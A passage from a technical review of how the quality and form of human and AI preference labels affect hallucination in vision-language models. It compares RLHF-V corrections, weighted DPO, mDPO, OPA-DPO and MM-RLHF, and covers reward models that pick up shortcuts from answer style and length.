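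People then checked descriptions of 50 new images and measured the share of words that were accurate, excluding analysis. When InstructBLIP always chose the most likely next word, training raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%. Another method left InstructBLIP unchanged, generated 64 descriptions and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on the same annotations. This reached 87% but took 64 times as much computation as writing one description.

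These figures come from training that ignored the analysis segments. When the researchers treated analysis as inaccurate, accuracy was 70%, no better than before training. With more random sampling, it was 58%, compared with 75% for the version that ignored analysis. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that discouraging this sentence made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe. Both versions used the same annotators' marks, so changing how training treated analysis was enough to remove the whole benefit.

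*HalLoc* (2025) introduces a later dataset of 155,000 samples with labels on individual tokens. *HalLoc* criticises M-HalDetect's long segments for mixing wrong words with correct ones and for not recording the type of error. Yu and colleagues object that M-HalDetect's annotators never supplied the right text. Training can make a wrong phrase such as "on a bench" less likely, but the label doesn't show what the model should have written.

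### Rewriting the wrong words

Corrections supply that missing text. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected answers to 1,400 prompts from Muffin, a VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and had people rewrite the wrong segments. The answers averaged 2.65 corrections each, or roughly 3,700 in total. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers, 10% attributes such as colour, and the rest actions and other errors.

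The training loss is DPO with a different way of scoring an answer. Ordinary DPO treats all tokens alike, but the weighted version gives tokens in corrected segments more influence:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. The weight $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by $N$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score.

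Suppose Muffin writes "A dog sleeps on a red sofa" and the annotator changes "red" to "blue". If each word is one token, $N$ is $6 + 5 = 11$, and the colour gets 5/11 (45%) of the total weight instead of 1/7. Now suppose training doubles the probability of "blue", halves that of "red" and doesn't change those of the other words. The chosen answer's score rises by $5 \times 0.693/11 = 0.315$, and the rejected answer's falls by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55. With equal weights and the same division by length, it would drop only to 0.64.

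The extra weight matters less than this suggests, because ordinary DPO doesn't divide by length. Its loss in the example would fall to 0.41, and the six shared words would already cancel. Dividing by length can also weaken that cancellation. If the annotator deletes "red", each shared word has a weight of 1/6 in the chosen answer and 1/11 in the rejected one, so training makes the shared words more likely. This is harmless if those words are accurate, but if the annotator missed that the dog is really a cat, training reinforces the mistake.

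The full recipe also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short human answers to questions about images, and stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object the text mentions. To test the models, annotators marked hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

| Training of Muffin | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
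|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full recipe with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Full recipe with weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| Full recipe with random cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

The 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate given in the paper's abstract is for object errors, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%. Tuning on VQAv2 alone, without preference labels, reduced that share to 65.1%, which is half of the improvement.

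The corrections are more likely to explain the reduction in object errors, because VQAv2 did not reduce those. VQAv2 accounts for most of the gain on numbers. Weighted and ordinary DPO differ by two percentage points, or three answers out of 146, too few to show that the weighting helped.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V still invented objects because they suit the scene, such as a person in an empty street. In living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for the ten most common objects was on average 9.2 points higher than its rate for the same objects across all images, while RLHF-V's was 1.7 points higher. Because RLHF-V invented these objects much less often overall, the relative increase was about 43% for both models. The corrections seem to have made invented objects rarer without making them less likely to suit the scene.

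### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

The comparison most often cited in favour of corrections comes from the same paper. Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 rankings about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF, and the resulting model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 200 corrected answers.

The ratio of eleven to one overstates the difference in human effort. On average, 200 corrected answers contain about 530 rewritten segments, and finding and rewriting an error presumably takes longer than choosing an answer. The answers also came from different models, with Muffin generating those that people corrected and versions of LLaVA generating those that people ranked. The rankings were on-policy in LLaVA-RLHF's own training, but they lost that advantage when Yu and colleagues used them to train Muffin.

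Corrections may lose some of their value in the same way. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of answers with a hallucination by 5.9%. Both are relative reductions, and the second is much smaller than Muffin's 26%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source. A better test would have people both rank and correct answers from one model, then train that model separately on the rankings and the corrections, with the same annotation budget for each.

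### Three datasets on one base model

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) removed some of these differences. They used ordinary DPO to train LLaVA-1.6-7B on three public datasets: RLHF-V, VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings of answers from 12 models) and POVID (existing answers into which GPT-4V inserted errors). They trained on each dataset in full and on a random sample of 5,000 of its pairs.

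| Training data | MMHal-Bench, graded with the image | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 2.99 | 81.8 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 3.00 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 3.07 | 88.1 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 3.26 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
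| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 3.35 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |

The first results column uses a version of MMHal-Bench in which GPT-4o grades answers with access to the image. The researchers switched to this version after disagreeing with about a fifth of the original grades, which were based on text alone. The last column gives the share of objects known to be in an image that the model's description includes.

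Human corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench scores at either dataset size. They also gave the worst scores for general answer quality (LLaVA-Bench) and for knowledge and visual reasoning (MM-Vet), and the resulting models mentioned fewer of the objects actually present. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore come from saying less. By contrast, training on all 80,000 VLFeedback pairs raised LLaVA-Bench by almost ten points but lowered POPE by more than four. Most of the LLaVA-Bench gain disappeared with 5,000 pairs, so in an earlier comparison at full size, an effect of the dataset's size would have looked like an effect of its labels.

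None of the six runs improved on the base model's MM-Vet score. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the datasets lack the specialised knowledge the test requires. Three of the runs lost less than one point, though, and scores can vary by more than that. For example, dropping about 700 of RLHF-V's 5,700 pairs changed its MM-Vet score by 2.6 points. The decline is clearest for RLHF-V at both sizes and for the full POVID dataset.

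POVID had reported a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5, the previous version of the same model, in which every dataset improved MM-Vet scores. The reversal suggests that results from one base model may not hold after even one upgrade. Much of the later research, including Alqahtani and colleagues' November 2026 audit of HSA-DPO's pairs, still uses the older model, so those findings may not apply to current assistants.

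The Apple comparison is fairer than the earlier ones, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the label's form. It used an enlarged version of RLHF-V with answers from several models, and it trained with ordinary DPO, which leaves out the weighting. The three datasets also have different prompts and images.

In a further experiment, Amirloo and colleagues varied only the source of the preferred answers. They took highly rated answers from VLFeedback, all to prompts that LLaVA had already seen in training, and had GPT-4 insert errors to make the rejected versions. The preferred answers came from GPT-4V in one set of 5,000 pairs and from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, in the other. The weaker model's answers worked about as well as GPT-4V's on MMHal-Bench (3.01 against 3.02) and better on LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8) and MM-Vet (42.2 against 40.1).

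### Preferred answers the model would rarely write

One possible reason is that GPT-4V's answers are too unlike the model's own. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can't teach a model to give answers it would almost never produce. Formally, the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

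Real models rarely give an answer exactly zero probability, but a milder version of the problem remains. DPO rewards relative increases, so a hundredfold increase in the probability of "blue" lowers the loss equally whether it is from 0.01% to 1% or from 1% to 100%. After the first increase, DPO treats the pair as largely learned and the pair has less influence on training, although the model would still write "blue" only once in a hundred attempts.

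To get around this, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 answer 4,800 prompts and GPT-4V correct the errors with as few changes as possible. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers and on good reference answers to the same prompts, so that it no longer gave such text a low probability. They call the method OPA-DPO, for on-policy alignment. On 200 heavily revised answers, DPO without this fine-tuning hardly changed the average log-probability of the corrected text, while OPA-DPO raised it considerably.

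| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | AMBER Hal, 7B | AMBER coverage, 7B | AMBER Hal, 13B | AMBER coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Adding fine-tuning to DPO roughly halved the share of descriptions with an invented object, from 22.6% to 11.6% for the 7B model and from 27.5% to 12.8% for the 13B model. It isn't clear whether the fine-tuning made DPO more effective or simply added its own benefit. For the 7B model, fine-tuning alone lowered the share by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1, which add up to about the 23.1-point reduction from using both. The 13B results better fit the theory that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective, because using both lowered the share by 19.0 points, while the separate reductions add up to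 only 14.7. On Object HalBench, however, using both reduced hallucination by less than the sum of the separate reductions at both model sizes.

Fine-tuning alone reduced hallucination and slightly increased coverage, while both versions with DPO described less of each scene. Sun and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on filtered data did not reduce hallucination, but their data did not include corrected versions of the model's own answers.

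GPT-4V wrote these corrections, so the experiment is about the distance between the preferred text and the model's usual output, not human labels as such. Human corrections like RLHF-V's should have less of this problem, since most of the corrected answer is still the model's own text. But the model may give a corrected word a low probability, especially if it can't detect the detail the word describes.

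Training a model to imitate text beyond its abilities can make it hallucinate more. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. The share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. The additional mentions explain part of the rise in object errors. If each mention had stayed as reliable as before, and errors were independent of one another, the share of answers with an object error would have risen to about 36%. The remaining increase suggests that the model learned to write the kind of detail GPT-4V writes without being able to see those details in the image.

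At the other extreme, the preferred answer can be the model's own, unaltered. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the rejected version by replacing about a fifth of the sentences with descriptions of objects that often appear in similar scenes. The same model wrote these descriptions without access to the image. No one checked the preferred answers, which could contain errors, but the rejected ones should usually have had more. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 images reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 51.0% to 38.1%, and training on 130,000 images reduced it to 23.2%. The method also helped LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, a newer model. A pair can therefore be useful even if its preferred answer is flawed, as long as the rejected answer has more of the errors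 that training is meant to reduce.

### Preferences a model can learn without the image

Even when a label is correct and the preferred answer is easy for the model to write, the image can have little effect on what the model learns. Suppose annotators check every image carefully, and the more accurate answer happens to be the longer one in 80% of pairs. A model that learns only to prefer longer answers will agree with 80% of the labels. That rule alone can reduce the average loss from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.50 at best, so much of the early progress doesn't require the model to use the image.

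To test this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. The two models scored similarly on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images did slightly better if anything.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image differs. The model sees the preferred answer with the original image, $I$, and with $I'$, a random crop of less than 20% of it. The added loss rewards the model for finding the answer more likely with the full image:

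$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|I',x)}\right)$$

Learning to prefer length doesn't lower this loss, because both terms contain the same answer. A second addition, called an anchor, penalizes making the preferred answer less likely than it was before training. Ordinary DPO can lower its loss even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood falls further.

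| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, none | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

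DPO and mDPO used the same pairs, labels and training settings, so the labels can't explain the difference between their results. Ordinary DPO did little for Bunny on Object HalBench, while mDPO reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 43.0% to 27.0%. Most of that reduction came from the image comparison, since the figure was 40.3% with the anchor alone. Bunny's coverage also fell, but LLaVA's rose slightly after mDPO, so LLaVA's improvement didn't come from describing less.

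The largest gain was on questions about things that aren't in the picture, which a model can't answer well from the text alone. Bunny's average score on these rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. MMHal-Bench has only about a dozen such questions, but the improvement is consistent with the model using the image more. OPA-DPO includes a similar image comparison, and removing it raised the 7B model's AMBER hallucination rate from 11.6% to 15.4%.

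Wang and colleagues trained Bunny on preference datasets of several sizes, and its MMHal-Bench results improved with more data under mDPO but not under ordinary DPO. A developer who saw only the DPO results might have attributed the lack of improvement to poor annotation.

The labels may also partly explain this result. GPT-4V supplied them, and VLFeedback's preferred answers contain noticeably more hedging than its rejected ones, even when the lengths are similar. If style decided many of the labels, removing the images would discard little information, whichever loss the researchers used. Ordinary DPO also raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score by only 0.17, which left little room for the two versions to differ. Repeating the test on human corrections would be more informative because the two answers in each pair have nearly the same style, and often only the image shows which one is right.

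## What reward models learn from better and worse labels

The effect of labels is easier to see in a reward model than in a finished assistant, because researchers can test the reward model directly on new pairs of answers. Even when the labels are correct, a reward model can learn to rely on the wrong features. For example, if one model's answers are usually preferred, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's writing style and make little use of the picture.

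### Rankings with written reasons

According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier sets of human preference labels for VLMs had fewer than 10,000 samples. Their dataset, MM-RLHF, has more than 120,000 preference pairs. They started with about 10 million questions, grouped them by image similarity and sampled about 30,000. Roughly 9,600 of these call for long answers about an image, 12,100 for short ones, and 2,100 are multiple choice. The rest concern video or safety. Four strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image question, and three answered each video question.

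More than 50 annotators worked on the answers for two months, while eight researchers supported them and checked quality. The annotators ranked the answers, scored each one from 1 to 5 on three criteria and wrote down their reasons. Long questions about images took over 8 minutes each on average according to the main text, or 6 according to the appendix. At 8 minutes each, the long questions alone would have taken almost 1,300 hours.

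Annotators could give two answers the same rank, which produces no training pair. Without ties, the full set of answers would yield about 167,000 pairs, so perhaps a quarter of the comparisons were ties. When all the answers tied, annotators added the correct or deliberately flawed answer described earlier. The flawed answer was a wrong option for multiple-choice questions and the original text with an added error for long answers.

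One example shows what the written reasons add. The question is whether a map of poverty rates in US states shows a higher rate for California than for Alaska. Both answers correctly say yes, but one puts California in the 8.7%–10.3% band and the other in the 10.4%–14.4% band. The ranking records only that the first answer is better, while the annotator's note adds that the second describes the map incorrectly.

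### Learning from the reasons

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open VLM. It first writes a critique of an answer and then uses the critique to produce a score. Training teaches it to imitate reference critiques, and to score the preferred answer higher with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the reference critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. After training, the model has to write its own critiques. The annotators' notes were too brief for good training text, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to speculate or add new judgements.

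| What the reward model used | Pairs in the right order | Questions with every pair in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 75% | 50% |
| Rankings and human reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Rankings and expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Rankings and expanded reasons, with human reasons supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

These results come from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, whose 170 pairs belong to only 46 questions. The percentages in the last column correspond to 23, 26, 31 and 40 questions, so adding human reasons to the rankings gained three questions. Even that gain is uncertain, because the category results for the rankings-only model add up to 26 questions, not 23, which suggests a misprint. The misprint is most likely in the video category, where the listed accuracy of 70% is impossible with 25 pairs. If it is in the total instead, the human reasons made no difference on this measure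 until GPT-4o expanded them.

Most of the improvement came from long answers. The model trained only on rankings ordered every pair correctly on 4 of the 10 long-answer questions. Training on human reasons raised that to 8, and training on expanded reasons raised it to 10. On the 20 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, the number fell slightly, from 14 with rankings alone to 12 with expanded reasons. Reasons plausibly help most with long answers, where one wrong detail can decide the ranking, but ten questions are too few to be sure.

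The 87% in the last row is not a realistic target for a deployed reward model, because a human note such as "the description is incorrect" almost reveals the ranking without the picture. With human reasons supplied, the model ordered every pair correctly on 39 of the 40 questions outside the safety category. This suggests that it can turn a good critique into a good score but often fails to write a good critique itself. On safety, it succeeded on only one of six questions even with the human reasons. When Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over several generated critiques, accuracy fell because some of the critiques were wrong.

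*Rationale Matters* (2026) continues this work by training a reward model to write better criteria for judging answers. The model scored 93.08% on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, compared with 85.71% for R1-Reward, an earlier model that also reasons before judging. The size of that improvement is doubtful because *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that R1-Reward's original evaluation always showed the preferred answer first. In that paper's own test, R1-Reward scored 57.5% on the same category.

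### Human labels and reward-model labels

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of labelling pairs for DPO, again starting from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In some versions, that model wrote eight answers to each question and a reward model ranked them. In the human version, annotators had ranked answers from other, mostly stronger models.

| Questions and answers | Source of labels | MathVista | LLaVA-Bench | OCRBench | ChartQA | Average |
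|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 59.9 | 91.0 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 59.4 | 93.0 | 61.2 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| MM-RLHF questions, assistant's own answers | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 59.0 | 93.1 | 61.9 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| MM-RLHF questions, assistant's own answers | MM-RLHF reward model | 59.6 | 95.6 | 64.0 | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| MM-RLHF questions, other models' answers | People | 60.6 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 |

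The fairest comparison is between the two versions that used MM-RLHF questions and the assistant's own answers, because they differ only in the reward model. The reward model trained on MM-RLHF's labels raised the average from 72.9 to 73.9. The version that used human labels reached 75.0, but it also had better answers to learn from. On hard multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues found that a small model sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. The model can't learn the right answer from a ranking of those attempts, so it helps to add a correct answer from GPT-4o.

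The human version had its largest advantage on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and did slightly worse than the MM-RLHF reward model on LLaVA-Bench. This fits the idea that the answers mattered as well as the labels. A better test would have people and the reward model rank the same answers.

None of these four benchmarks measures hallucination, but Zhang and colleagues tested for it after training on the full dataset. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, a difference of seven descriptions if the test used 300. POPE scores rose by about one point or less, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench didn't change. Conversation and safety improved far more. The assistant's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%.

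Careful labelling therefore didn't guarantee a large reduction in hallucination. One possible reason is that the overall rankings combine faithfulness with helpfulness and ethics, so an annotator may reasonably prefer a useful answer with a small visual error to an accurate but unhelpful one. The dataset also scores each answer separately for faithfulness, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of these scores. Training on pairs that differ mainly in faithfulness would test whether combining the criteria limited the reduction.

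The full training run also used the reward model to adjust how much each human-labelled pair counted. It replaced the fixed $\beta$ in DPO with

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. With the default settings of $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 for pairs with no gap towards 0.15 for pairs with a very large gap. Zhang and colleagues say this gives clear pairs more influence. DA-DPO also raises $\beta$ for pairs with large gaps, but this is meant to give easy pairs less influence. Pairs with a raised $\beta$ count for more early in training and for less later.

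Zhang and colleagues also tried using the assistant's implicit rewards to set $\beta$, without success. They suggest that the human rankings contained little noise to correct, or that a VLM's implicit rewards are too unreliable to guide the adjustment. The second possibility matters for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which have succeeded in text experiments but rely on implicit rewards to find wrong labels.

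### Correcting five public datasets

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared reward models trained on public preference data before and after correction. They started with 470,000 pairs of their own. GPT-5.2 scored the answers in most of the pairs, and the rest came from human comparisons of generated images. They then added five public datasets: VLFeedback, POVID, MM-RLHF, RLAIF-V (AI feedback aimed at hallucination) and WildVision-Battle (votes from users comparing two models).

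Their correction process has three steps:

1. Several existing reward models score both answers in each pair. If they favour the rejected answer on the whole, the pair has a negative preference strength. The researchers reverse the labels of the most negative half of these pairs.
2. Their own reward model, trained on the initial data, scores the pairs. A pair stays in the dataset if the model agrees with its label.
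3. For the remaining pairs, several VLMs judge which answer is better, each seeing the answers in both orders. The majority vote becomes the new label, and the researchers discard ties.

They then retrain the reward model on the combined data and use it to repeat the last two steps on the whole training set. They correct RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback in the first round, and WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF in the second.

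| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Mean of the three | All test pairs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| With uncorrected public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| With corrected public data | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

Doubling the data without correcting it lowered pooled accuracy by 3.9 points, yet the mean of the three benchmark scores rose slightly. This happened because the mean weights each benchmark equally, although Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 of the 6,128 test pairs and MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170. The model got about 240 more pairs wrong on the large benchmark and 14 more right on the small one. It probably improved on the small benchmark because MM-RLHF was one of the added datasets, although the researchers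 removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks.

Correction raised pooled accuracy from 75.5% to 80.5%. The corrected dataset was only about 13,000 pairs smaller, less than 3% of the public pairs, so most of the improvement probably came from changing labels, not deleting pairs. *Learning What Matters* took a stricter approach to a similar collection of seven datasets, keeping a pair only if three VLM judges all agreed with its label. This removed 22.4% of about 414,000 pairs. Neither the 3% nor the 22.4% is an estimate of how many labels were wrong, because the judges could also reject correct labels on difficult pairs.

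Using the corrected public data raised the score by only 1.1 points over the initial data. Almost all of that gain came from VL-RewardBench, while accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench stayed at 79.3%. In this experiment, bad labels therefore lowered accuracy more than the additional good labels raised it. However, the correction also made the public labels agree more with the VLMs that relabelled them and with a reward model trained mostly on GPT-5.2's scores. Having people relabel a sample would show how often the changes corrected a real mistake.

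Deleting most of a dataset can also work, at least for some tasks. In *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,000 difficult pairs and kept the 2,500 on which their reward model's answer had the lowest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low when nearly all the probability goes to one option.

| Training pairs | Hallucination | Reasoning | All of VL-RewardBench |
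|---|---|---|---|
| All 17,000 | 76.50 | 68.77 | 71.37 |
| 2,500 most certain | 68.49 | 84.54 | 71.13 |
| 2,500 most certain, in order of certainty | 76.50 | 88.33 | 77.15 |

Selecting the pairs and presenting the most certain ones first raised overall accuracy by almost six points but left hallucination accuracy the same as with the full dataset. Selection without ordering lowered hallucination accuracy by eight points. The filter does not use the labels, so it keeps a wrongly labelled pair if the reward model is confident about it. The results show that a small dataset can be enough, but they are weak evidence that the deleted labels were wrong.

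### Learning which model wrote the answer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained reward models on samples from individual datasets. The model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs was 94.7% accurate on MM-RLHF's own benchmark but only 51.2% accurate on VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing. The model trained on 50,000 of the team's own pairs was 77.1% accurate on the MM-RLHF benchmark and 75.9% accurate on VL-RewardBench.

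They suspect that writing style is the cause. A fixed group of models wrote the answers in MM-RLHF, and the stronger models won more often. Suppose one model's answers beat another's in 80% of comparisons, and the two models have recognisably different styles. A reward model could then get 80% of these pairs right by identifying which model wrote each answer, without checking either answer against the picture. This method would not help if the same model wrote both answers in a test pair.

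This can happen even if every label is correct. In Yu and colleagues' terms, style is a shallow feature $Y_s$ that happens to correlate with the true preference $Y_p$. More careful annotation wouldn't remove this correlation, but choosing the answers to compare differently might. In most of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' pairs, the same model wrote both answers, so there is less difference in style to learn.

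The reward model released with MM-RLHF provides some further evidence that the problem lies in the data, because it started from a different VLM and also scored about 50% on VL-RewardBench. Training on the written reasons evidently didn't prevent this. But style may not be the whole explanation, since the model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs did fairly well on Multimodal RewardBench, scoring 75.7%. VL-RewardBench also concentrates on hallucination and on pairs that small VLMs misjudge. The datasets being compared differed in their questions and the source of their labels as well as their answers. To isolate style, researchers could rewrite all of MM-RLHF's answers in one style, keep the human labels and train again.

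### Judging answers without the picture

The wording of an answer can reveal its label in other ways too. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on three datasets from the Apple comparison in the previous section, then tested each model on new pairs from all three. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
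|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model had trained on and 68.1% on the others. VLFeedback transferred best, and a sample of 3,000 of its 79,000 questions worked almost as well, so its size was not the reason. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) reports a similar decline for a reward model aimed at hallucination, from 82.05% on its own held-out pairs to 67.68% on VLFeedback.

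Li, Wen and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the training dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. POVID's labels were the easiest to predict from text alone, with 99.5% accuracy. GPT-4V inserted errors into POVID's rejected answers, often as descriptions that have little to do with the question. A reward model can therefore learn to reject irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they are true.

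The result for RLHF-V is more surprising. Its original and corrected answers share most of their text, yet a reward model given no images ranked the corrected answer higher 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for one given images. Perhaps some hallucinations are recognisable as typical model errors even without the image, or the human-written passages stand out from the surrounding text.

Answer length explains part of the text-only accuracy. The corrected answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would be right about two thirds of the time. The bias in this dataset therefore favors longer answers, contrary to the earlier worry that annotators would mostly delete text and teach models to prefer short ones. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so the wording must contain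 other clues.

To test whether reward models trained with images also guess the labels from text, Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images at test time. Accuracy fell by an average of only 2.8 points, which suggests that the models had relied mostly on text. On unfamiliar datasets, the models with images were also 39.5 points more accurate on pairs that a text-only model got right than on pairs it got wrong. Some of that difference may reflect difficulty, since a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

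Their remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and give each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}}$$

The two losses measure how badly each model predicts the label. Suppose the main model gives a label a probability of 80%. The weight is then 0.19 if the text-only model gives that label 95%, and 0.88 if it gives 20%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose labels are hard to guess from the text. With this weighting, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

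The weighting also has an advantage over the label-correcting methods described earlier, which tend to favour the majority label. In the bench example, 44% of labels favour the accurate caption. If the text-only model has learned these proportions and the main model has no preference yet, the weights raise the accurate caption's effective share to about 48%, which reduces the bias without reversing it. But the text-only model will also fail to predict labels that are wrong by chance, so random errors get more weight too.

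### Benchmark accuracy and hallucination after training

A reward model that judges new pairs more accurately should produce a more faithful assistant. The most useful comparison comes from *Learning What Matters*, which used seven reward models to label pairs made from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset, then trained the same assistant on each set of labels. Before training, the assistant averaged 3.2 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench.

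| Reward model | All of VL-RewardBench (%) | Hallucination pairs (%) | Assistant's MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 41.2 | 38.3 | 3.9 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2 | 50.5 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.8 | 58.6 | 4.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.2 | 65.3 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.5 | 72.5 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 73.0 | 79.8 | 4.2 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

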